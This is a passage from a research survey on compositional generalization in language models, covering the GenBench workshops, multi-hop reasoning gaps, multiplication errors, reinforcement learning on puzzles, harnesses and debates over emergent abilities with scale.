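The first GenBench workshop took place in Singapore on December 6, 2023. In the call for papers, GenBench (2023) invited researchers to contribute to a collaborative benchmarking task modeled on BIG-bench but limited to non-i.i.d. tests. They could submit a new dataset, a new split of an existing one, or a task for prompted models. The organizers especially wanted tests of fairness, of languages other than English, and of models whose training data the experimenters don't control, which were the gaps the review had found. The workshop accepted seven full papers for the benchmarking task,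 along with 11 other papers and six short abstracts.

Two of the tasks address who decides what to withhold from training. In the proceedings, which GenBench (2023) also summarizes online, Maike Züfle, Verna Dankers and Ivan Titov describe new splits for hate speech detection. They clustered posts by a model's hidden representations, the patterns of internal activity that the posts produce, and used the clusters to divide the data. This tested the model on regions of its internal space that training had not covered.

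Züfle and colleagues applied this to two datasets and four pretrained models, and the models failed catastrophically on the new test sets. A split built with one model was also hard for others, but no clear surface property of the posts explained the difficulty. The method therefore finds weaknesses that a person choosing splits by hand would probably miss, but it doesn't identify them. In GenBench's terms, the property τ that determines which side of the split an item goes on depends on the model, which makes the shift hard to describe in ordinary words.

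Anssi Moisio, Mathias Creutz and Mikko Kurimo took the method behind CFQ, which keeps the parts similar between training and test data but makes their combinations differ, and applied it to Europarl, a collection of translated debates from the European Parliament. Their combinations are grammatical relations between words, such as a particular noun as the object of a particular verb. Translation systems must handle relations that were missing from their training data. The procedure is automatic, so researchers can repeat it with little effort for other languages and datasets. It addresses the complaint that compositional tests use artificial data, although it still requires control over the training set.

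The best paper award went to a third benchmark, GenCodeSearchNet, which tests whether models can match a description in ordinary language with the right piece of program code. Andor Diera and colleagues say that the GenBench taxonomy motivated the benchmark. Most such tests use the same popular programming languages as the training data, but GenCodeSearchNet adds a hand-checked set in R, which many scientists use but such datasets often overlook. Diera and colleagues tested both finetuned models and models that received only a prompt.

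Another workshop paper, by Michael Wilson and Robert Frank, returned to SCAN. Several types of network consistently handled withheld combinations of actions and functions, but only if each action had occurred with other functions in training. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump".

### The 2024 task: measuring the shift

The second workshop took place in Miami on November 16, 2024. This time GenBench (2024) devoted the benchmarking task entirely to large language models and focused it on assumed shifts. Participants had to choose from three existing tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), HumanEval (programming problems) and SiQA (questions about social situations). They then had to devise a measure of how far a test is from a particular collection of training text, and produce at least 200 new examples that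 are farther away. The permitted collections, C4, RedPajama and Dolma, are public, and participants could search them with What's In My Big Data.

The design was sensible because it replaced an assumption about the data with a measurement. It would also have recorded the size of the shift, which GenBench's evaluation cards leave out. But it works only for models trained on public data. For a commercial model, researchers would have to assume that the private training data resemble C4 or Dolma, so the shift would again be an assumed shift.

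The 2024 task produced only two full papers, compared with seven the year before, according to the second workshop's proceedings (GenBench, 2024). The number of other full papers stayed at 11, so interest in the workshop had not collapsed. The 2024 task demanded more than the previous one, since participants had to develop a measure of distance as well as a dataset.

### What became of the platform

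In 2023, the organizers planned to put the best submissions on a "GenBench 1.0 leaderboard" and then test many models on them. A year later, they still wanted a shared platform, but their call for papers no longer mentioned a leaderboard. The project's code page has four repositories, including the website and the task collections from 2023 (now archived) and 2024. None of the named repositories is for a leaderboard. The organizers therefore seem to have collected tests but never built the public leaderboard they had planned.

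GenBench also seems to have been largely inactive since the 2024 workshop. The ACL Anthology's entry for the series, *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)*, lists proceedings only for 2023 and 2024. The survey was supposed to grow as researchers submitted new papers, but the interactive charts of its results on GenBench's website cover "more than 400" papers, about as many as the preprint.

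The taxonomy has had some influence. It motivated GenCodeSearchNet, and researchers still cited it in 2026. But researchers can cite it without filling in an evaluation card or changing how they test their models. Xu and colleagues, for example, cite it only to say that compositionality matters for both practical and cognitive reasons.

### Estimating compositionality without a split

Xu and colleagues try to avoid combination leakage by showing a language model every example in a small dataset and asking it to write a program that produces the outputs from the inputs. If the model has understood how the parts combine, the program should be short, because the model can define each part's effect once instead of listing every combination.

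The idea comes from a theory that defines compositionality through compression. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something:

compositionality = K(outputs) / K(outputs | inputs)

The denominator is the length of the shortest program that produces the outputs when given the inputs. The more the inputs shorten this program, the higher the ratio. Nobody can compute K in general, but the length of any correct program is an upper limit on it, so Xu and colleagues score a language model by how short its program is.

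In their task, each input has four letters. The first is A or B, the second C or D, the third E or F, and the fourth G or H, which makes 16 possible inputs. The output is a grid of 16 cells, each containing a dot or a star. Each letter determines four cells and has no effect on the others. For example, if the first letter controls the top row, A might always produce "star, dot, dot, star" there, and B "dot, star, star, dot".

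Program length also depends on irrelevant matters such as the names of variables. Xu and colleagues therefore convert each program into a table of rules and count the letters and cells in it. A fully compositional table has eight rules, one per letter, each linking one letter to four cells. Its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A table that just lists all 16 inputs with their complete grids has a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every input that the program gets wrong adds another 20, the cost of listing that input separately. The score is then:

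C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280

Here L is the size of the table plus the penalty for errors, limited to between 40 and 320. A perfect compositional program scores 100. The same program with one wrong answer has L = 60 and scores about 93. A program that lists everything scores 0, even though all its answers are correct.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on four layouts, with 30 randomly generated sets of rules for each. The table shows the average scores of five of the models.

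| Model | Each letter controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93 | 43 | 30 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 | 85 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four layouts are equally compositional, since each letter independently determines four cells. But scores fell sharply as those cells moved farther apart in the text, which lists the grid row by row. Even when each letter determined a whole row, DeepSeek-R1's score dropped from 90 to 27 once the rows were no longer in the same order as the letters. The score therefore depends heavily on how easy the pattern is to notice, and pretraining may well have made some patterns easier to notice than others.

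A low score can also have different causes. GPT-4o usually wrote short programs that were wrong for nearly every input. With random cells, o3-mini wrote programs that were almost always correct but listed nearly all the examples. Such programs meet the formal requirement of giving the right grid for every input, so o3-mini may have chosen a safe solution instead of failing to find the rule. Poor programming is a less likely explanation, because when Xu and colleagues stated the rules in English, the four models they checked turned them into correct programs at least 98% of the time.

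Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary test, showing a model eight of the 16 examples and asking for the output of an input it had not seen. Qwen-Max answered correctly every time when letters controlled rows, but its programs scored 47. With 2 × 2 blocks, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 87% correctly, but its programs scored 2. The new score and the ordinary test therefore measure at least partly different abilities. Researchers disagree about whether predicting a new combination or writing down the rule behind it is what matters for compositionality.

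Both this experiment and the ordinary test avoid leakage because the experimenters generated new rules at random. For any fixed layout, each of the 16 cells can have its star with either of two letters, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of rules, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the right one in pretraining. The missing split does not add to this protection, since the ordinary test withholds examples and is protected just as well.

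Natural language does not offer this protection, because a model has already learned the meanings of its words in pretraining. Xu and colleagues claim only that their method reduces the effect of leakage "to some extent". The method is also hard to extend to more realistic tasks, since it converts programs into tables using handwritten rules that may not cover the programs other models write.

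## Whether large language models combine what they know, 2022–2026

Researchers can rarely withhold combinations from a language model's training text, but they can instead ask the model about each part separately and then ask a question that requires both parts.

### The compositionality gap

Answering "What is the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place?" requires two steps, called hops, one from *Hamlet* to Denmark and another from Denmark to Copenhagen. Denmark is the bridge between them. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions of this kind about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found that the models often failed a two-hop question even when they could answer both single hops, and called this the compositionality gap.

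Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models:

compositionality gap = items with both steps right but the combination wrong / all items with both steps right

Suppose a model gets both steps right on 80 of 100 questions and answers the combined question correctly for 48 of those 80. The gap is then 32/80, or 40%. The other 20 questions are left out of the calculation because the model lacks at least one of the facts it would have to combine.

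Khandelwal and Pavlick used 18 tasks. Four of them look like this:

| Task | Input | Intermediate result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish translation | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Singer of a song, then birth year | Heartbreak Hotel | Elvis Presley | 1935 |
| Country of a landmark, then capital | Taq-i Kisra | Iraq | Baghdad |
| Add 10, then double | 699 | 709 | 1418 |

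Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed to combine the two steps on 20% to 100% of the items for which it solved both steps separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks, using 100 items per task.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
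| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini, which reasons in writing first | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size, and the gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. Written reasoning helped o4-mini a lot and DeepSeek-R1 less.

Part of this gap probably comes from the prompts, which never stated the task. A model given songs paired with years has to infer that the years are the singers' birth years rather than, say, release dates. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, the gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

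Studies with explicit questions also find a gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains of facts. The models answered nearly every single-hop question correctly but solved only 11 to 14 of the chains, depending on the model and the wording. Their typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models that answered both parts of a question correctly still failed the whole question in up to 18% of cases.

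A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined facts, either. One of the 20 chains leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model could answer "Paris" just because the tower is there. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

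### Answers that skip the intermediate result

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate result inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and only the last one is meant to produce a word. A technique called the logit lens converts the internal state at an earlier layer into words as if that layer were the last. If the model finds the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" in two steps, "authentic" should appear in the middle layers, before "auténtico".

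The intermediate result appeared in nearly every item of that task. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. Even two arithmetic tasks that differed only in whether the model added 10 or 100 gave different results. Overall, 82% of items showed either a strong sign of the intermediate result or almost none.

The difference depended largely on how the model represents words. For some tasks, adding the same vector to any input's vector gives a result close to the vector for the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the evidence that the model computed an intermediate result (r² = 0.65). The model may therefore have learned "film to director's birth year" as one operation, much as the networks trained on PCFG SET seem to have learned "reverse echo" as one chunk.

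To check whether the model used the intermediate results, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied an internal state from one run into another. For example, they could take the state representing one word's opposite during a translation into German and insert it while the model was translating a different word's opposite into Spanish. This made the original Spanish answer less likely and the Spanish answer for the inserted word more likely, so the intermediate result affected the output in these tasks. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies.

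The evidence for direct answers is weaker, because the logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form. Direct answers were often right, since signs of an intermediate result were only weakly related to a task's accuracy (r² = 0.22). One would expect the two-step route to work better on new combinations, but Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test this.

### Why writing out the steps helps

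Models often find the bridge and still give the wrong answer. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the lower layers find the bridge, the upper layers use it to look up the second fact, and this second lookup is the bottleneck. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes models that retrieve the bridge correctly but often don't use it in their upper layers.

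Without written steps, the model has to do both lookups in one pass through its layers. If it identifies Denmark only in a late layer, few layers remain to find the capital. Once the model has written "Denmark", the word becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers. The second lookup is then an ordinary question about the capital of Denmark, which the model has probably seen many times.

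The same procedure made networks perform worse on PCFG SET because it gave them strings longer than any in training. Writing out steps therefore helps only if the model can handle the intermediate results as inputs, as it can with a common word like "Denmark".

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorized answers by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models combined two invented facts well when they could write out the steps, but failed when they could not. Even without written steps, they could combine an invented fact with a real one. A real fact has usually appeared in many contexts, which may make it easier to combine with another, as the familiar "turn left" was easier than "jump" in SCAN.

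Newer models are better at combining facts in a single pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and made the models answer immediately. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions and 7% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol but still fails some of the harder ones, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (2026).

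A model may also have all the knowledge a problem requires but fail to work out which steps to take. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, found that models solved more mathematics problems when the prompt broke each problem into smaller questions. They concluded that the models had the necessary knowledge but did not combine it without help. However, the smaller questions also give the model a plan, and planning is often the hardest part of solving a mathematics problem.

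### Multiplication and compounding errors

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known case against composition in language models, tested models on logic puzzles, a number-selection problem and multiplication. Multiplying long numbers is a good test because it takes many easy steps. GPT-4 solved 59% of problems with two three-digit numbers. It solved 4% of those with two four-digit numbers, according to a summary of the study (Dziri, 2023). Examples with written steps raised the three-digit figure to 92%, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed near zero.

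Dziri and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering the smaller sizes almost exhaustively. It became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training data showed every step. Training far beyond the point where accuracy leveled off, at a cost of $50,000, did not help.

They argued that the models match patterns from training. Some patterns give part of an answer without the full calculation. For example, 47 × 83 must end in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21. The models got such digits right even when the rest of the answer was wrong. The partial calculations needed for a problem also appeared more often in the training data when the model solved the problem than when it failed. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written steps,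 so the model can't have derived those answers properly.

The last finding is strong evidence of shortcuts. The link with training frequency is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned real rules would probably also make fewer mistakes on the steps it had practiced most.

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and no mistake can be repaired, the chance that all n steps are right is:

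(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the model has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, but at 0.01% the chance rises to 99%.

It also changes if the model can repair mistakes. Let c be the chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again at the next step. Over a long calculation, the chance of being right then approaches:

c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assumed that c, the chance of recovering from an error at each step, is tiny, because a model that continues from a wrong number will reach the right one only by luck. If the model checks its work and repairs one error in five at each step, and its chance of making a new error is ε = 1% per step, then its chance of being correct levels off at about 95% as the calculation gets longer.

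Since then, developers have begun training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and a model that can run a program doesn't need to work through a multiplication itself. Dziri and colleagues also had no access to GPT-3's internals, and Csordás and colleagues had shown that settings such as position numbering strongly affect how small transformers handle longer inputs. Although the 2023 results are good evidence about GPT-3 and GPT-4, they are therefore weak support for the idea of a permanent limit.

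### Reinforcement learning on number puzzles

Training that rewards only the final answer can produce some of the generalization that Dziri and colleagues did not find. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

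Replacing the numbers in a Countdown solution with letters gives its pattern, so 9/3 + 1 becomes A/B + C. After merging patterns that are mathematically the same, 18 patterns remain for three numbers and 96 for four. Standard Countdown datasets consist mostly of easy additions, so Park and colleagues built a new one with nearly equal numbers of examples for most patterns.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers, using a variant of the group-based method that Fu and Liu applied to SCAN. Each answer earned 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 if it was correct. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which answered each test puzzle 32 times.

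| Numbers in the puzzle | Before training: at least one of 32 answers right | After: at least one right | After: average accuracy | After: all 32 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 (in training) | 36% | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| 5 (new) | 8% | 75% | 46% | 15% |
| 6 (new) | 2% | 45% | 17% | 2% |

The model clearly improved on longer puzzles, which is evidence of productivity. But it was unreliable on them, solving 45% of the six-number puzzles at least once and only 2% every time.

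To test new combinations without extra length, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C from the training data, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it. For each pattern, they gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model ten test puzzles, sampled 1,024 answers to each, and counted how often it used the withheld pattern correctly.

| Withheld pattern | Before training | After training |
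|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 of 10,240 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

So the model learned to use patterns that its reinforcement learning never included, though very unevenly. It could already write most of them before this training, and it had surely seen expressions like 9/3 + 1 in pretraining. The experiment shows that the model learned when to apply these patterns by practicing other ones, but not that the patterns were new to it.

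### The lookahead bottleneck

Some patterns were harder than others of the same length. The easiest were balanced, such as A/B + C/D, where each side of the main operation has two numbers. The hardest usually had a single number on the left and a complicated expression on the right.

The example 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 is notoriously difficult for people. A model writes from left to right, so it must write "8 ÷" before the expression in brackets. Choosing that start for the right reason requires working out in advance that the brackets will equal one third. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck. When division was the main operation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly 61% of the time if the right side was more complicated, 77% if the left side was, and 88% if the two sides were balanced. The 7-billion-parameter model's figures were 80%, 83% and 91%.

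Park and colleagues tested this explanation by writing the expressions in a form such as div(add(1, 2), 3), where the operation always comes before both of its numbers, so the model has to look ahead whichever side is complicated. The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns then mostly disappeared, as expected. When they trained a model on correct answers instead of rewards, it learned the four-number patterns in the opposite order, with right-heavy patterns first. The difficulty therefore comes from how the model searches for answers as well as from the puzzle.

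They also examined a model that writes mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. In its supervised training data, 35% of the proofs that split into two parts at the start had most of the work in the second part. After reinforcement learning, this was true of 29% of the proofs the model wrote for such problems. This fits the lookahead bottleneck, but the comparison is indirect because they had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning.

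### Whether to practice the parts or the whole

Countdown puzzles always combine at least two operations. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could instead practice operations singly and combine them later. Their tasks used data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer. In a single-skill task, the model might have to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at a given place. In a composed task, it receives a series of insertions and deletions and has to give only the final list.

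He et al. distinguish three levels of composition. The first repeats one skill, such as insertion. The second mixes skills, so the model must switch between them. The third has branches that the model solves separately and then merges. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single skills and another on composed tasks, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested both on lengths up to 30.

The copy trained on single skills improved at them, but it barely improved on composed tasks at the first level and improved little or not at all at the second. Its scores at the third level soon fell to nearly zero as problems got longer. The copy trained on composed tasks did much better on those tasks and about as well on single skills, although its scores also fell steeply on long third-level problems. Two other models showed the same pattern at the second level, as did a model that had to call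 software functions in a small trial.

The two copies trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained on composed tasks practiced several times as many operations as the other. The extra practice could explain part of its lead, but not the result at the third level, where both copies performed single operations almost perfectly and only the copy trained on composed tasks could combine them.

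He and colleagues also proved a bound on how often a model fails a composed task, given its error rate on single skills:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on the single-skill training distribution. C measures how well that training covers the situations that come up in composed tasks. To calculate C, one divides each situation's expected number of appearances in a correct run by its share of the single-skill examples, then takes the largest result.

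In a ten-step task where each of ten situations appears once per run and makes up a tenth of the training examples, C = 10. A model with a 1% error rate therefore fails on at most 10% of runs. C is at least the number of steps, provided the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake.

A model can be 99.9% accurate on single skills and still fail every composed task. This happens if it always gets one situation wrong, and that situation comes up in only one of 1,000 training examples but in every composed task. He et al. use a similar example to prove that no guarantee based on single-skill accuracy alone can hold for tasks of every length.

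The bound optimistically assumes that a model performs an operation as accurately in the middle of a long task as it does alone. It also does not hold for many branching tasks, which can offer several possible next operations at once, because a model that has practiced only single operations has never had to choose between them.

In the other direction, a second theorem shows that errors do not accumulate. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the composed task, a model can't make first-step mistakes more often than it fails whole tasks. Good performance on composed tasks therefore guarantees good performance on the single operations that begin them, but only for the inputs those tasks start from. If every composed task started from an empty list, the theorem would guarantee only that the model can insert an item into an empty list.

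The model trained on composed tasks improved only modestly when the tests required skills absent from training, such as working in several dimensions.

### Splitting a task into familiar pieces

All of these experiments require the network to do the whole task itself. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, moved part of that work into the harness, the software around a language model that manages its context, tools and calls to other models. The simplest harness puts everything the model has done so far into its next prompt, so as a task continues, the prompt gets longer and less like anything in training.

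The Recursive Language Model, the harness that Zhang and colleagues favor, keeps the material in a separate store. The main model writes a program that can search the store, cut out pieces and send each piece to a fresh copy of a model. To count the spam in 10,000 messages, for example, the main model might write a program that divides them into batches of 50, has a model label each batch and adds up the results. With 80,000 messages, the same program makes eight times as many calls, but the prompts don't get much longer.

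Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution" because, although the whole task is new, each model call receives a familiar kind of input that the model can handle. The exact input need not have occurred in training. They checked whether the inputs were in-distribution partly by measuring whether the calls gave correct answers, so the term is a little circular as an explanation of success. In GenBench's terms, the distribution is assumed.

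They trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on short versions of six kinds of task, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. At the extreme, training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and test texts had 2 to 4 million. With the Recursive Language Model, scores on long tasks rose along with scores on short ones. Without a harness, the model often improved on the short training tasks, but the gain carried over poorly to long ones. Training also carried over between subjects. For example, a model trained to sort general questions into categories got better at detecting spam.

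The results were less impressive on eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share a method of solution with the training tasks:

| Setup | Qwen3-30B, average score | Qwen3.8-27B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive Language Model, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on artificial tasks designed for these benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
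| After supervised training on solved artificial tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The harness lowered the weaker model's score, and training on the short tasks only brought it back to about its original level. The stronger model gained a lot from the harness alone. Its best result came after training on artificial tasks that a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, had designed after seeing separate examples from each benchmark. The last two rows therefore show that a model can learn a suitable way to divide a task, but not that it would have found one by itself.

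### Whether the network or the program does the composing

In the spam example, ordinary code splits the messages and adds up the counts. It does this equally well for any number of messages because it applies the same rule to every item, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine does with "P and Q". Since the program does much of the composing while the task runs, success with such a harness doesn't show that the network inside has become systematic.

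A suitable harness makes a general solution easier to express, but the network still has to find that solution and may write a bad program instead. Zhang and colleagues also tested a harness called Pi, which could call other models and keep long texts in a file. On tasks that code alone could not solve, models using Pi often learned habits that worked only for short texts, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

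Another experiment shows a compositionality gap at this level. Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks that their best trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in random groups of four, so that solving one task revealed the next. At the same success rate per task, the model would have completed about 90% of the groups (0.975⁴), but it completed 55.2%. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2%. After supervised training in how to do so, it completed 77.5%.

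### Small failures and solved mathematical problems

AI systems solved several open mathematical problems in 2026. Proofs of such results usually require many correct steps in combination.

These results are compatible with failures on two-hop questions, because the tests impose conditions that a research system can avoid. Many of the tests require a small or older model to answer immediately, without tools, and measure its average accuracy. A system working on an open problem can reason at length, try many approaches and discard those that fail. It needs to succeed only once, as long as it or someone else can recognize the success. In the Countdown study, the same model solved 45% of six-number puzzles at least once, but its average accuracy on them was 2%.

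A low score on a small controlled test is therefore weak evidence of the most that a whole system can do. It can still show how a network fails when it has one attempt and nobody checks the answer, which is how people often use chatbots. The proofs don't establish that the same system will reliably combine two familiar facts in an everyday question. Zhang and colleagues accept both points, describing language models as able to solve superhuman tasks but still unreliable at compositional generalization.

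## Scale, data coverage and the prediction of new capabilities, 2022–2026

A modest improvement on each part of a task can produce a large improvement on the whole. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, or 11%, of such tasks. At 90% per step it completes 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and at 99% it completes 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. Longer tasks make the change more abrupt:

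| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see almost no progress as the model's per-step accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, then rapid progress over the last five points. This matters for safety because developers choose safeguards partly by what a model can do, and a dangerous ability that takes many steps could appear with little warning.

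### When the steps are not independent

A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time could complete anywhere from 0% to 90% of the tasks. It completes 90% if it misunderstands one task in ten, gets every step of those tasks wrong, and makes no other mistakes. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every task, with the mistakes spread evenly across the ten steps, it completes none. If errors are independent, it completes about 35%.

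The chance of an error can also change as a task goes on. A model that checks its work may fix an early mistake, while a long history of earlier steps may make its prompt unlike anything in training. Zhang and colleagues' model completed far fewer groups of four tasks than it would have if its errors were independent. So the multiplication argument explains why progress can look sudden, but the success rates of the steps alone are not enough to calculate success on a long task.

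### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which progress looked sudden. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

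Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric often creates the jump. If an answer has five tokens and only an exact match counts, the score is roughly p⁵, where p is the chance of getting one token right. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A score that gives credit for each correct token rises steadily over the same range.

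Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with partial credit, and the jumps in performance largely disappeared. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that exact matching might disguise gradual improvement.

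Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that people often care about exact matches. A model that outputs 37 instead of 38 for the sum of 15 and 23 has not solved the problem. This seems right for many practical tasks, since a program that almost runs is of little use, and an attacker who completes all but one step of a break-in has failed to get in.

These positions are mostly compatible, because Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether a jump is predictable and Wei asked whether it matters. A smooth metric can help with prediction. Taking the logarithm of p¹⁰ gives 10 × log p, which turns the product into a sum that changes gradually. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's average log success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

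Partial credit is also flawed, because a model can earn it without learning the task. The models Dziri and colleagues tested often used a shortcut to get the last digit of a product right while getting the rest of the answer wrong. A rising score for individual digits would therefore be weak evidence of when a model will be able to multiply.

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that scores on several tests stayed near chance until a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. They saw the same pattern with metrics that give credit for small changes in probability, so the choice of metric does not explain every jump in scores.

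### Products and luck in training

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Maya Okawa and colleagues studied sudden improvement in a network small enough for controlled experiments. They trained an image generator on shapes with two possible forms, two colors and two sizes. Of the eight combinations, the training data contained only a base combination, such as large red circles, and the three that differ from it in one property. The network then had to draw the other four.

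The network that Okawa and colleagues trained learned combinations that differ from the base in two properties before the one that differs in all three. Accuracy on that last combination stayed low for much of training and then rose quickly. They attribute this to multiplication, since a small blue triangle is correct only if its size, color and form are all correct. At 50% accuracy on each property, the product is 13%, and at 90% it is 73%. They tracked one network during training, so the result shows how a jump can arise during training but does not directly show that one would arise between models of different sizes.

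A jump can also come from chance differences between training runs. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small transformers and tested them on longer sequences than those in training. At some model sizes, copies that differed only in their random seeds split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of copies in each group changed gradually as model size increased.

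If 20% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, the average success rate rises by 40 percentage points, but a developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing a failure followed by a success. It would look as if the larger size had produced the ability. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once, so they can't easily rule out chance as the explanation. This possibility is worth taking seriously because chance differences between runs also had large effects on results for lookup tables and COGS.

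### Whether scale produces compositional generalization

Early results on scale were mixed. *-CFQ* found in 2020 that new combinations remained difficult at every training size, though more data kept helping. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), a 2022 study of language models that translate sentences into formal queries found that, after finetuning, larger models usually did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. When the models instead learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but smaller finetuned models still beat them.

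In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug trained standard networks on families of tasks built from reusable modules. They found that increasing the amount of data and the size of the network was enough for generalization to new combinations of modules, provided the training tasks sufficiently covered the space of possible tasks. This held for different ways of describing the task to the network.

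They also proved that a standard network can approximate a broad class of such task families with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. If each task consists of five choices with ten options each, there are 50 modules but 100,000 possible tasks, and the network's size needs to grow only with the number of modules. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but as the lookup tables showed, training may not find them.

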